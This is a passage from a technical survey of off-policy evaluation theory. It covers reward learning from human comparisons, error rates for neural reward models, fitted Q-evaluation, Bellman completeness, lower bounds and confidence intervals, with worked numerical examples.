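By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $(\sum|p-q|)^2$ is at most $4H^2$, so a small Hellinger distance means small errors in the choice probabilities. This also limits the errors in the rewards, because an option's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its choice probability to that of the zero-reward option. True rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the network's outputs between −1 and 1, so every true or fitted probability is at least 6%, and taking the logarithm magnifies an error at most 16-fold. If rewards could reach 5 and outputs could range from −5 to 5, the factor could be as high as 44,000, for the same reason that the logistic curve is so flat at large differences.

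What remains is the size of the network. Ignoring logarithmic factors, $\log N$ is proportional to the number of nonzero weights, and Li and colleagues take about $e^{-m/\alpha_r}$ weights to be enough for an accuracy of $e$ (here $e$ is the approximation error, not the base of the exponential). The expected squared error in the reward is then at most of order

$$e + \frac{e^{-m/\alpha_r}}{K_{HF}},$$

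and setting $e=\varepsilon_0^2$ gives the theorem. The best network size makes the two terms equal, at $e = K_{HF}^{-\alpha_r/(\alpha_r+m)}$. Taking the square root gives the root-mean-square error:

$$K_{HF}^{-\alpha_r/(2\alpha_r+2m)}.$$

In ordinary regression with smooth functions, the approximation error enters as $e^2$ rather than $e$. Balancing $e^2$ against the second term gives the faster rate $K_{HF}^{-\alpha_r/(2\alpha_r+m)}$. With $\alpha_r=2$ and $m=2$, halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons under Li and colleagues' rate and 8 times as many under the regression rate.

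The slower rate appears to come from the proof rather than from the use of comparisons. Li and colleagues allow for the worst case, in which the closest function's log-likelihood is $2e$ below the true reward's on every comparison. But the true reward maximises the expected log-likelihood, so a small deviation from it lowers the log-likelihood by only order $e^2$ on average. For $e=0.01$, the average loss is at most about 0.00005, compared with a worst case of 0.02. A proof that used the average loss and accounted separately for chance variation should recover the usual rate.

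### The cost of learning the feature map

The step about network size has a more serious problem. This objection comes from a new check, not a published critique. The network must approximate two functions: $f_h$, which has $m$ inputs, and the feature map $\psi_h$, whose inputs range over the $d$-dimensional surface. Li and colleagues allow about $e^{-m/\alpha_r}$ weights for each. But the approximation result they rely on requires about $e^{-d/\alpha_r}$ weights for a function on a $d$-dimensional surface, even if the function has few outputs. They use $d$ in the exponent themselves when they approximate the Q-function, which has the same inputs as the feature map.

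A special case shows that a better proof could not close this gap. If $m=1$ and $f_h$ is the identity, the feature map is the reward itself, and the assumptions allow any reward function on the $d$-dimensional surface with smoothness $\alpha_r$ and values between 0 and 1. With $\alpha_r=2$, the theorem would then imply an error of order $K_{HF}^{-1/3}$ whether $d$ is 2 or 200.

No method can achieve this for large $d$. Divide the surface into cells of width $w$, and let the reward have a small bump in each cell, either upwards or downwards. Smoothness limits the height of the bumps to about $w^{\alpha_r}$, so it takes about $w^{-2\alpha_r}$ comparisons to tell which way one of them points. There are about $w^{-d}$ cells, and if the comparisons are evenly spread, each cell gets about $K_{HF}w^d$ of them. When $w$ is about $K_{HF}^{-1/(2\alpha_r+d)}$, this is barely enough, and with slightly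 narrower cells any method gets a sizeable fraction of the bumps wrong. Its error is then at least of order

$$w^{\alpha_r} = K_{HF}^{-\alpha_r/(2\alpha_r+d)}.$$

With $\alpha_r=2$ and $d=20$, this is $K_{HF}^{-1/12}$. Halving the error would take 4,096 times as many comparisons, not the 8 times that the theorem implies.

The low-dimensional rate therefore does not follow from the stated assumptions. With the correct number of weights for the feature map, and smoothness of at least 1, the same proof gives $K_{HF}^{-\alpha_r/(2\alpha_r+2d)}$, with $d$ in place of $m$. The rate with $m$ would hold if the analyst knew the feature map in advance, as in Zhu and colleagues' linear model, or if a small network could compute it, for instance because it is a linear projection of the recorded numbers. A much smoother feature map would also suffice, but with $d=20$, $m=2$ and $\alpha_r=2$ its smoothness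 would have to be at least 20.

The difference matters because Li and colleagues use the small number of features to explain why a modest set of human comparisons can be enough to train a reward model, and because the same exponent enters their final bound on the policy value. Their explanation may still be right for language models, where pretraining could supply most of the feature map, but it then depends on the pretraining as well as on the reward having few features.

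### Clear-cut preferences and regret

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, also fit a deep network by maximum likelihood, but they do not assume that the reward depends on only a few features. They consider a single decision with a finite set of actions and require the comparisons to connect all the actions. If the reward has $d$ inputs and smoothness $\alpha_r$, their bound on the root-mean-square error is of order $n^{-\alpha_r/(4\alpha_r+2d)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $\alpha_r=2$ and $d=20$, this is $n^{-1/24}$, close to the $n^{-1/22}$ of Li and colleagues' corrected bound. Both rates are far slower than $n^{-1/12}$, the limit from the bump argument.

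Luo and colleagues are mainly interested in regret, which is the average reward lost by taking the action with the highest fitted reward instead of the truly best action. They show that the regret bound improves when people's preferences are clear-cut. Let $p(s,a')$ be the probability that a rater in state $s$ prefers the best action to an alternative $a'$. Their margin condition requires that, for every alternative and every $t$ between 0 and 1/2,

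$$\Pr_s\left(p(s,a')-\tfrac12\le t\right) \le c\,t^{\mu/(1-\mu)}.$$

The parameter $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1, and a larger value means near-ties are rarer. The share of states in which the best action wins at most 55% of the time is no more than $0.05c$ if $\mu=0.5$, and no more than about $0.000006c$ if $\mu=0.8$.

Under this condition, Luo and colleagues bound the regret by a constant times the squared reward error raised to the power $1/(3-2\mu)$. Without the condition they give a power of 1/3, and as $\mu$ approaches 1 the power approaches 1. With their bound on the squared error, regret falls as

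$$n^{-\alpha_r/[(2\alpha_r+d)(3-2\mu)]}.$$

When the fitted reward favours the wrong action, the loss is at most the sum of the errors in the two actions' rewards. Averaging this bound over states gives a power of 1/2 without any margin condition. The theorem therefore improves on this elementary argument only if $\mu$ is above 1/2, and comparing its power with 1/3 overstates the benefit of clear preferences.

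In simulations with 16,384 training comparisons, Luo and colleagues made some choices ambiguous by redrawing their probabilities from between 40% and 60%. Regret rose with the share of ambiguous choices. When they instead increased the network's size, regret first fell and then rose, though a wide range of sizes did nearly as well as the best.

Low regret does not imply an accurate estimate of a policy's value. Regret depends only on which action has the highest fitted reward, whereas evaluation depends on the size of the fitted rewards for the actions the target policy takes. In the tutoring example, suppose the true rewards for giving a stuck pupil a hint and an exercise are 0.6 and 0.2, but an analyst estimates them as 0.9 and 0.1. The program would still choose the hint and have no regret in that state, but the estimated reward for each hint would be 0.3 too high.

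Clear-cut preferences can make evaluation harder. If teachers chose the hint 99.3% of the time, a single comparison would nearly always identify the better action, but measuring the hint's advantage with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 15,000 comparisons.

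## Fitted Q-evaluation when rewards are recorded

To value a policy over several steps, the analyst has to account for the reward for each action, the states the action leads to, and the rewards the target policy would collect from those states. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) does this with a chain of regressions. Most of the theory about its error assumes that the log contains the rewards themselves.

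### The algorithm

Suppose the log holds $K$ records for each step, each with a state $s_k$, an action $a_k$, a reward $r_k$ and a next state $s'_k$. FQE starts at the end of the episode, where nothing remains to be earned, and works backwards:

1. Set the fitted Q-function after the last step, $\hat Q_{H+1}$, to zero.
2. For each record at step $h$, compute a regression target. This is the record's reward plus the average of $\hat Q_{h+1}$ at the next state, over the actions the target policy would choose there.
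3. Fit a function of state and action to these targets by least squares. Call it $\hat Q_h$, and move on to step $h-1$.
4. After step 1, average $\hat Q_1$ over the starting states and the target policy's first actions. The result is the estimated policy value.

In symbols, with $\mathcal F$ as the class of functions the analyst is willing to fit,

$$\hat Q_h = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(f(s_k,a_k)-r_k-\sum_{a'}\pi_{h+1}(a'\mid s'_k)\,\hat Q_{h+1}(s'_k,a')\Big)^2.$$

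Least squares estimates the average target for each state and action, and the true Q-value is such an average. The formula uses the target policy's probabilities but not the behaviour policy's, so the analyst doesn't need to know how the behaviour policy chose the logged actions.

### Forty episodes by hand

In a simple two-step example, the decision-maker first picks action a or action b and receives no reward. Action a leads to a good state with probability 0.8 and otherwise to a bad one. The second step involves no choice, and the reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state. The target policy always takes a, so its value is 0.8.

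The behaviour policy takes action a only a quarter of the time. In 40 logged episodes, 10 took action a, and 7 of those reached the good state. Of the 30 that took action b, suppose 15 reached it.

FQE first fits the second step. The recorded reward was 1 on all 22 visits to the good state and 0 on all 18 visits to the bad state, so the fitted values are 1 and 0. At the first step, the ten records with action a have seven targets of 1 and three of 0. FQE averages these targets and returns 0.7 as the policy value. It also estimates 0.5 for action b, but the target policy never takes b.

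An error of 0.1 is unsurprising here because the standard error with ten relevant records is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/10}\approx0.13$. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 64 episodes that start with a, or about 256 episodes in total.

The 30 episodes that started with b were still useful, because half of them recorded the reward in the good state. If that reward were random, they would make the estimate of its mean more precise. This pooling lets FQE avoid the exponential growth of importance sampling. In the earlier problem, the behaviour policy flips a coin between two actions for 20 steps and the target policy always takes the same one. Jiang and Xie use a one-state version to show that the problem should be easy. Among 1,000 episodes, probably none matches the target policy at all 20 steps, but about 500 match it at any given step. FQE adds up 20 averages of about 500 rewards each.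 If each reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the true value is 10 and the standard error of the estimate is about 0.1.

### How one-step errors add up

Each regression introduces its own error and inherits the errors of the later ones. Let $g_h(s,a)$ be the new error at step $h$: the value that $\hat Q_h$ should have taken, given the already fitted $\hat Q_{h+1}$, minus the value it did take. The total error at step 1 is then $g_1$ plus the average error at the next state, which in turn is $g_2$ plus the average error after that. Continuing to the end gives

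$$v^\pi-\hat v^\pi=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_\pi\big[g_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

In the 40-episode example, $g_2$ is zero and $g_1$ is 0.1 for action a, so the whole error comes from $g_1$. The errors add rather than multiply because each one is only averaged as it is carried back to the start, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it.

The average in this formula runs over the states and actions that the target policy visits, whereas a regression keeps errors small on the logged ones. A measure of distribution shift, the restricted chi-square divergence $\chi^2$, links the two:

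$$\big|\mathbb E_\pi[g_h]\big|\le\sqrt{1+\chi^2_h}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\big[g_h^2\big]}.$$

The regression targets can be as large as $H$, so the typical size of $g_h$ is proportional to $H$. Summing over $H$ steps gives the factor $H^2$ in the main bounds.

*Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach with neural networks. Its proof takes the absolute value of each $g_h$ before applying the inequality, although its measure of shift covers only $g_h$ itself. Keeping the signs, as in the sum above, corrects this step and leaves the final bound unchanged. The paper also assumes fresh, independent records for every step, so the later fit $\hat Q_{h+1}$ is independent of the data used at step $h$, and each step is an ordinary regression problem.

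Adding up the errors from each step is useful only if the fitted values stay under control. Ji and colleagues ensure this by capping the network's outputs at $H$. A linear regression has no such cap, and the transition model it implies need not consist of valid probabilities, so each backward step may magnify the values from the previous one. A magnification of 5% per step becomes a factor of 2.7 over 20 steps, but 50% per step becomes a factor of more than 3,000. The guarantee for linear functions therefore requires enough data to keep the magnification to about $1/H$ per step.

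### Linear functions

Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, study Q-functions that are weighted sums of $m$ known features. They assume Bellman completeness, meaning that a backward step applied to any such function gives another one. The rewards and transition probabilities are the same at every step, so all $N$ logged transitions can go into each regression. For large $N$, the error is of order

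$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2}{N}}.$$

With $N=KH$ for $K$ episodes, this equals $H^{3/2}\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)/K}$. Doubling the horizon therefore requires eight times as many episodes for the same absolute error. The number of features affects this main term only through the shift, but it also affects a remainder that shrinks as $1/N$ and the minimum amount of data, which is of order $mH^3$.

Duan and Wang also prove a nearly matching lower bound. They take a decision process and shift its transition probabilities slightly towards high-value states. If the shift is of order $1/\sqrt N$, the data can't reliably distinguish the original process from the shifted one. But the shift applies at every step the target policy takes, and the shift at step $h$ affects all later rewards, so the policy's values in the two processes differ by order $H^2/\sqrt N$. For at least one of the processes, any estimator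 therefore has probability at least 1/6 of being wrong by about that much.

Their illustration has two states, which pay 1 and 0 per step. The target policy starts in the paying state and never leaves it, whereas the behaviour policy stays put only with probability $z$. The features allow the analyst to infer the target policy's transitions from the behaviour policy's, but less and less reliably as $z$ approaches one half:

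$$1+\chi^2=1+\frac{1}{(2z-1)^2}.$$

This is 5 for $z=0.75$ and 101 for $z=0.55$, so the second case needs about 20 times as much data. At $z=0.5$ the behaviour policy's records look the same from both states, so no amount of data is enough.

The two bounds have the same rate, but for the same failure probability of 1/6, their constants differ by a factor of at least 50, which corresponds to a factor of 2,500 in data. The upper bound also applies only above a minimum sample size. With 10 features, 20 steps and 95% confidence, that minimum is at least 155 million transitions, even when every problem-dependent constant takes its most favourable value.

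When states and actions are finite in number and each has its own fitted value, the dependence on the horizon improves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, give the variance of the estimate for large $K$ as $\sigma^2/K$, where

$$\sigma^2=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\Big[\rho_h^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(r_h+V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h\big)\Big].$$

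Here $\rho_h$ is the probability that the target policy visits a state and action at step $h$, divided by the same probability for the behaviour policy, and $V_{h+1}$ is the expected reward from the next state onward. In the 40-episode example, $\rho$ is 4 for action a, which occurs in a quarter of the episodes. The variance is therefore $\tfrac14\times16\times0.16/40=0.016$, and its square root is the standard error of 0.13 found above.

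If $\rho_h$ never exceeds $C$, then $\sigma^2$ is at most $C$ times the sum of these one-step variances along the target policy's path. That sum can't exceed the variance of the total reward, which is at most $H^2/4$. The required number of episodes therefore grows as $H^2$ rather than $H^3$, in line with the result of Yin and colleagues for a fixed policy. This argument doesn't apply to Duan and Wang's illustration, where the uncertainty comes from the behaviour policy's random moves and the target policy's total reward doesn't vary.

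### Smooth functions and deep networks

A fixed list of features rarely captures the Q-function of a system observed through images. Ji and colleagues instead fit convolutional networks, the standard type for images, and let them grow with the data. They assume that a backward step applied to any network in the class gives a function of smoothness $\alpha$. Like Li and colleagues, they assume a small intrinsic dimension $d$, even if each record consists of $D$ numbers. Their bound on the average error is of order

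$$H^2\kappa\,K^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\kappa$ is the average of $\sqrt{1+\chi_h^2}$ over the steps.

Earlier bounds for networks had the recorded dimension $D$ in the exponent. To see why the change matters, take $\alpha=2$ and put different dimensions into the formula:

| Dimension in the exponent | Rate | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $K^{-1/4}$ | 16 times as much |
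| 20 | $K^{-1/12}$ | 4,096 times as much |
| 100 | $K^{-1/52}$ | about $4.5\times10^{15}$ times as much |
| 18,000 | $K^{-1/9002}$ | about $10^{2710}$ times as much |

The first and last rows correspond to Ji and colleagues' experiment on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. Four numbers describe the task's state, but the researchers gave the network colour images instead, with 18,000 numbers each at high resolution and 4,500 at low resolution. The behaviour policy followed the target policy 80% of the time and otherwise acted at random. The target policy's true value was about 65.2 over 100 steps.

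| Records per step | High resolution | Low resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 60.4 ± 2.8 | 60.0 ± 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 67.0 ± 1.8 | 68.0 ± 2.3 |
| 20,000 | 65.0 ± 1.6 | 65.1 ± 2.0 |

Quadrupling the number of pixels made little difference. The theory predicts no change in the exponent, but it allows some effect through the bound's constant, which depends on $D^{3\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$. If the bound grows in proportion to this factor, the high-resolution images make it 2.8 times larger, and offsetting that would take 64 times as much data. The experiment shows no such effect, but it covers a single task with only mild distribution shift, and three sample sizes are too few to check the rate itself.

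A small intrinsic dimension doesn't make the problem easy. The number of records per step that the bound requires for an error of $\varepsilon$ is of order

$$\left(\frac{H^2\kappa}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2+d/\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha=2$, doubling the horizon multiplies this by 256 when $d=4$ and by almost 17 million when $d=20$, compared with 8 for linear functions. The smoothness assumption can also be strong. Ji and colleagues require $\alpha\ge d/p+1$, where $p$ sets how evenly the smoothness must hold across the surface. If it must hold everywhere ($p=\infty$), $\alpha=1$ is enough, but for $p=2$ and $d=20$, $\alpha$ must be at least 11.

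These figures come from an upper bound, but some structural assumption is necessary. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Learning on Low-Dimensional Manifolds by Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites a lower bound by Gao and Han showing that, without low-dimensional structure, single-step problems require a number of samples at least exponential in the recorded dimension.

### Confidence intervals

The bounds above contain quantities the analyst doesn't know, such as the distribution shift, so the analyst can't use them as error bars for an estimate. Duan and Wang provide a bound that the analyst can compute from the data and that holds for any sample size, but it is very wide. With 10 features, 20 steps, 10,000 transitions and a ridge penalty of 1, it is over 150 times as wide as a 95% interval based on the normal distribution, even if that interval assumes the largest possible variance.

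The narrower interval relies on a large-sample approximation. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the error of FQE, multiplied by $\sqrt K$, approaches a normal distribution with an explicit variance. In the 40-episode example, the approximation gives the interval $0.7\pm1.96\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/10}$, or 0.42 to 0.98, which includes the true value of 0.8.

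Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers function classes with a fixed number of parameters and three continuous derivatives, again under Bellman completeness. Its conditions exclude most neural networks, although they present it as applicable to them. The common ReLU networks aren't differentiable everywhere because the ReLU function has a kink at zero. The theorem also requires a unique best set of parameters, which networks generally lack because swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing the function.

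Analysts can use the bootstrap instead of working out the variance. They draw $K$ episodes from the log with replacement, run FQE on the new dataset, and repeat this many times. The spread of the new estimates around the original one approximates the spread of the original around the true value. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (Hao, Ji and colleagues, 2021) proves that this works for linear functions as the data grow. It also shows that no unbiased estimator has a smaller large-sample variance than linear FQE.

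The bootstrap has to draw whole episodes, because transitions within an episode depend on one another. In a simulated task where an agent walks along a cliff edge, Hao and colleagues found that drawing single transitions badly distorted the estimated error distribution, while drawing whole episodes gave nearly the correct one. The confidence intervals were still too narrow with 10 episodes, and Hao and colleagues recommend more than 50.

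Wang and colleagues' method for finite problems does not need complete episodes. They estimate the transition probabilities from the log, simulate episodes from the resulting model under the behaviour policy, and run FQE on those. The model can combine fragments of different episodes, so the method would suit data like those of Li and colleagues, which consist of separate transitions for each step, if the states were few enough to count.

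In a two-state problem with 100 episodes, the 95% intervals from simulated episodes were narrower than those from resampled episodes, with average widths of 1.36 and 1.53, and both contained the true value a little over 90% of the time. But on the cliff task with 50 episodes, the intervals from simulated episodes contained the true value only 72% of the time, compared with 93% for resampled ones. An estimated model can't generate transitions that never occurred in the log, so it understates the uncertainty about rarely visited states. With 500 episodes, the two methods performed about equally well.

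All of these intervals assume recorded rewards. Zhang and colleagues and Hao and colleagues use the recorded rewards in the regression targets, and Wang and colleagues draw simulated rewards from them. If an analyst uses rewards fitted to human comparisons as if they were recorded, the interval is for the policy's value under the fitted rewards. In the tutoring example, an error in one fitted reward raised the estimate from 1.35 to 1.50. More transitions would only narrow the interval around 1.50, until it almost never contained the true value.

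## Why good data coverage is not enough for fitted Q-evaluation

The error bounds for FQE described so far all depend on Bellman completeness. Ordinary regression needs only realizability, meaning the function class contains the function to be estimated. For FQE, this would mean that the class $\mathcal F_h$ for each step contains the true Q-function $Q_h^\pi$. But the regression at step $h$ estimates the result of applying a backward step to the previous fit $\hat Q_{h+1}$, not to the true Q-function. The previous fit contains errors, so it could be almost any function in its class. Bellman completeness therefore requires that a backward step take every function in $\mathcal F_{h+1}$ to a function in $\mathcal F_h$. Realizability does not imply completeness, but completeness implies realizability, because the true Q-functions come from applying backward steps to the zero function after the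 last step.

### An error that grows at every step

An example problem has two states, A and B, and a single action. Both states lead to B, and every reward is zero, so every Q-value is zero. The analyst fits functions of the form $f(A)=\theta$, $f(B)=2\theta$, which include the true Q-function. Half the records at each step start in A and half in B. The target policy starts in B and stays there, so the data cover its path well.

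Suppose noise at the last step makes the estimate $\theta=0.01$ instead of 0. One step earlier, the regression target is 0.02 for both states, since both lead to B. Least squares minimises $(\theta'-0.02)^2+(2\theta'-0.02)^2$, which gives $\theta'=0.012$. The error grows by 20% with each step back. In a 20-step episode the estimated policy value is 0.64 instead of 0, and in a 50-step episode it is 152, three times the largest possible total reward.

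With exact rewards and unlimited data, the last fit would have no error to magnify. Discounted problems without a last step are worse, because FQE starts from an arbitrary guess and repeats the same backward step until the estimates settle. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error in the example grows by 8% per round, so any nonzero guess moves away from the truth. Jiang and Xie cite a general result from 1996 that FQE can diverge even with infinite data, exact fits and a one-parameter class that contains the true Q-function.

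The example also shows that enlarging a class can break completeness. The class that contains only the zero function is complete here. Adding the other multiples of $(1,2)$ breaks completeness, because a backward step turns $(\theta,2\theta)$ into $(2\theta,2\theta)$. Allowing any pair of values restores completeness. In ordinary regression, a richer class at least brings the best available fit closer to the truth. Jiang and Xie point out that this is not guaranteed for FQE, which makes it hard to choose a class.

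Completeness holds when states and actions are few enough that the analyst can fit a separate value for each pair. It also holds for linear functions in a linear Markov decision process, where the probability of each next state is an inner product $\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s')$ with known features $\phi$, and the reward is linear in the same features. The average of any function of the next state is then linear in $\phi$, so a backward step always gives another linear function. But if the reward is learned from comparisons with a neural network whose output is not linear in $\phi$, backward steps lead out of the linear class, even though they would stay in it under the true reward.

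### Two ways of measuring an error

*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025, revised 2026) attributes the growth to a mismatch between the two operations in each backward step. The Bellman step averages next-state values. This can increase the root-mean-square size of an error over the logged data, but not along the target policy's path. The reverse is true of the regression.

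| | Error at A | Error at B | Size over the data | Size along the target policy's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0158 | 0.020 |
| After the Bellman step | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0200 | 0.020 |
| After the regression | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.0190 | 0.024 |

Neither the Bellman step nor the regression increases the error under its own distribution, but together they increase it under both. Completeness prevents this because the result of the Bellman step is already in the function class, so the regression changes it only because of noise.

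### Limits that apply to every method

Two lower bounds show that no algorithm, fitted Q-evaluation or otherwise, can succeed in general with only realizability and good coverage.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, study Q-functions that are linear in $d$ known features. Their assumptions are favourable:

- The Q-function of every policy, not just the target policy, is linear in the features.
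- The feature vectors have length at most 1, and at every step the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix in the data is $1/d$, the largest value possible. The data therefore cover all directions of feature space equally.
- The records include rewards, which lie between −1 and 1.

Even so, for any method there is a problem on which it needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to estimate any policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9. With a single step, least squares would succeed under the same assumptions with a number of samples proportional to $d$.

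In the hard problem, each step has $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state. The episode visits only special states, but the data contain only ordinary ones. The features make a special state worth $\sqrt{d/2}$ times as much as an ordinary state whose action leads to the next special state, so the value grows by this factor with each step back from the end of the episode. With $d=20$ and $H=10$, the policy value is 0 if the average final reward in the ordinary states is 0, and 1 if that average is 0.00001. Individual final rewards are either 1 or −1, so detecting the difference takes on the order of ten billion observations.

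This result might hold only because the special states are missing from the data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rule out that explanation by requiring the data to cover the states and actions themselves. Under their condition, concentrability, no policy visits any state and action at any step more than $C$ times as often as that pair appears in the data. In their hard problems, $C$ is 16, there are two actions, and the function class contains only two functions, which include the Q-function of every policy. Any method still needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ records, where $S$ is the number of states. They prove this for policy learning with discounted rewards, then extend it to evaluating a fixed policy and to episodes of three steps.

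In the three-step version, the target policy's first action leads to a random member of a hidden subset of many intermediate states. States in the subset lead to X with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise to Y. The other intermediate states lead to Z with probability $\beta$ and otherwise to Y. The reward is 1 at X, 0 at Y and $\alpha/\beta$ at Z, so all intermediate states have the same value. The data include all intermediate states equally often, but never the reward at Z, which no policy can reach.

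| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden subset | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| $\alpha$ | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| $\beta$ | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of intermediate records leading to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Value of the target policy | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The overall frequencies are identical, so only repeated visits to the same intermediate state can distinguish the cases. A state that has led to X once will do so again with probability 1/4 in case 1 and 1/2 in case 2, but repeats are rare when there are many states. The dataset size covered by the proof grows slowly, with the cube root of the number of states. With $10^{18}$ states, the proof covers datasets of up to 50,000 records, and any method given that much data will pick the wrong case with probability at least 1/4 in at least one of the two cases. But the number of possible images or texts has no practical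 limit, so no guarantee based only on realizability and concentrability can hold for them.

The two-function class is far from complete. In case 2, applying a backward step to the Q-function from case 1 gives 1/2 on the hidden subset and 1/6 on the other intermediate states. A complete class would need a separate function for each possible subset, and the number of subsets grows exponentially with $S$.

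Foster and colleagues call this problem over-coverage, because the records from unreachable states hide the information in the others. If the logged episodes had all begun at the start state, every intermediate record would have come from the hidden subset, and the share leading to X would have revealed $\alpha$. But requiring the data to come from actual policies doesn't remove the difficulty. Foster and colleagues prove that even then, the number of records must grow either polynomially with the number of states or exponentially with $C$ or the effective horizon.

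Both lower bounds assume that information about rewards comes from the logged transitions. Human comparisons could come from outside that data and might help. In Foster and colleagues' problem, about a hundred comparisons between Z and X would reveal the case, because Z pays 1/3 in case 1 and 1 in case 2. If people compared only the states in the transition data, the lower bound would still apply, since only Z's reward differs between the cases. In the problem with special states, comparisons that included those states would also reveal the answer quickly. However, Wang, Foster and Kakade construct a second version in which the hard-to-detect difference is in the transitions, so better information about rewards would not help.

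### Reweighting the regressions

One remedy is to run the regression under the target policy's distribution. To do this, Van der Laan and Kallus weight each record by how often the target policy visits its state and action, relative to how often they occur in the data, and leave the rest of FQE unchanged.

They work with discounted rewards. Their target distribution $d_\beta$ starts from the logged states, follows the target policy and counts visits $t$ steps later in proportion to $\beta^t$. If $\xi$ is the starting distribution and $d_\beta P_\pi$ is the distribution one step after $d_\beta$, then

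$$d_\beta=(1-\beta)\,\xi+\beta\,d_\beta P_\pi.$$

One step later, therefore, no state and action can be more than $1/\beta$ times as likely as under $d_\beta$. Averaging next-state values can increase the root-mean-square error by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt\beta$, discounting multiplies it by $\gamma$, and a regression under $d_\beta$ can't increase it. The error thus changes by a factor of at most

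$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt\beta}$$

per round, which is below 1 whenever $\beta>\gamma^2$.

In the two-state example with $\gamma=\beta=0.9$, the weights reduce A's share of the regression from 50% to 5%. Each round then multiplies the error by 0.91 instead of 1.08, consistent with the guaranteed factor of 0.95. With a fixed horizon, the same argument shows that exact weights for each step would keep errors from growing. A would then have zero weight in the regression, and the error would stay at its initial value of 0.01.

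In practice, the analyst has to estimate the weights. The bound on the error in the Q-function then has four parts:

- The error from stopping after finitely many rounds shrinks geometrically.
- The distance from the true Q-function to the nearest function in the class enters multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma/\sqrt\beta)$.
- The statistical error of the regressions grows with the size of the weights and the complexity of the class.
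- The error in the weights enters only in combination with the extent to which backward steps lead out of the class.

The last part disappears under completeness. Under realizability, it shrinks faster than the error in the weights if the functions are smooth. For functions of four variables with smoothness 2, it shrinks like the square of that error.

The method needs realizability for both the Q-function and the weights instead of completeness, and the true weights must have upper and lower bounds. The theory also requires a convex function class, which excludes standard neural networks. On a version of CartPole with 25,000 transitions per dataset, estimated weights reduced the average error in the policy value from 6.0 to 5.1 and improved the estimate in 44 of 50 datasets. The modest gain suggests that the mismatch was not the main source of error in that task.

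A learned reward would add error through the regression targets, but it would not break the contraction, because neither the weights nor the factor $\gamma/\sqrt\beta$ depends on rewards.

### Using whole episodes

Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025, revised 2026), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, replace completeness with a requirement on the form of the data. The log must consist of complete episodes from a known behaviour policy. They also assume concentrability with constant $C$ and Q-functions that are linear in $d$ known features for every policy. A number of episodes of order

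$$\frac{C^5H^7d^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, is then enough to estimate the policy value to within $\varepsilon$.

Their method skips states where the choice of action hardly matters, because completeness can fail there even when every Q-function is linear. Suppose one action gives an immediate reward of 1, while another gives 0.5 and leads to a state with value 0.5. Both have a Q-value of 1, so their features may be the same, and then no linear function of those features can represent the different immediate rewards. To skip such states, the regression target adds up the logged rewards until the episode reaches a state where the choice matters, and uses the fitted Q-function only there. With the right skipping rule, backward steps stay within a somewhat larger linear class. If the method skips only states where the actions' Q-values differ by at most $a$ under every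 policy, the policy value changes by at most $Ha$.

The analyst doesn't know the right rule in advance, so the method considers all rules of a certain form and discards those that leave the Q-values too uncertain. From the rest, it picks the rule under which skipping changes the target policy's estimated Q-values least. Tkachuk and colleagues know of no computationally efficient way to do this. The method also needs far more data than is practical. With $C=2$, $H=10$, $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the formula gives 320 billion episodes, while the exponential expression $(d/2)^H$ gives only about 10 million.

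A learned reward could break the method's assumptions, because the Q-functions under that reward would have to be linear for every policy, and linearity under the true reward doesn't guarantee this. Tkachuk and colleagues say that their results extend to approximately linear Q-functions, so a reward error that was small everywhere would probably only weaken the guarantee. The method also can't use the separate transitions in Li and colleagues' setup, because it adds up rewards across skipped states, which requires consecutive steps from the same episode.

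### One weight per record

Li and Jiang (2026), in *Q-MMR*, assume only that the class contains the target policy's Q-function and that the logged episodes are independent. Their method gives every record its own weight, starting at the first step and working forwards. At step $h$, it chooses weights $w_h^{(i)}$ for the $n$ records so that, for every function $f$ in the class, these two averages are as close as possible:

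$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_h^{(i)} f\big(s_h^{(i)},a_h^{(i)}\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_{h-1}^{(i)}\sum_{a}\pi_h\big(a\mid s_h^{(i)}\big)f\big(s_h^{(i)},a\big).$$

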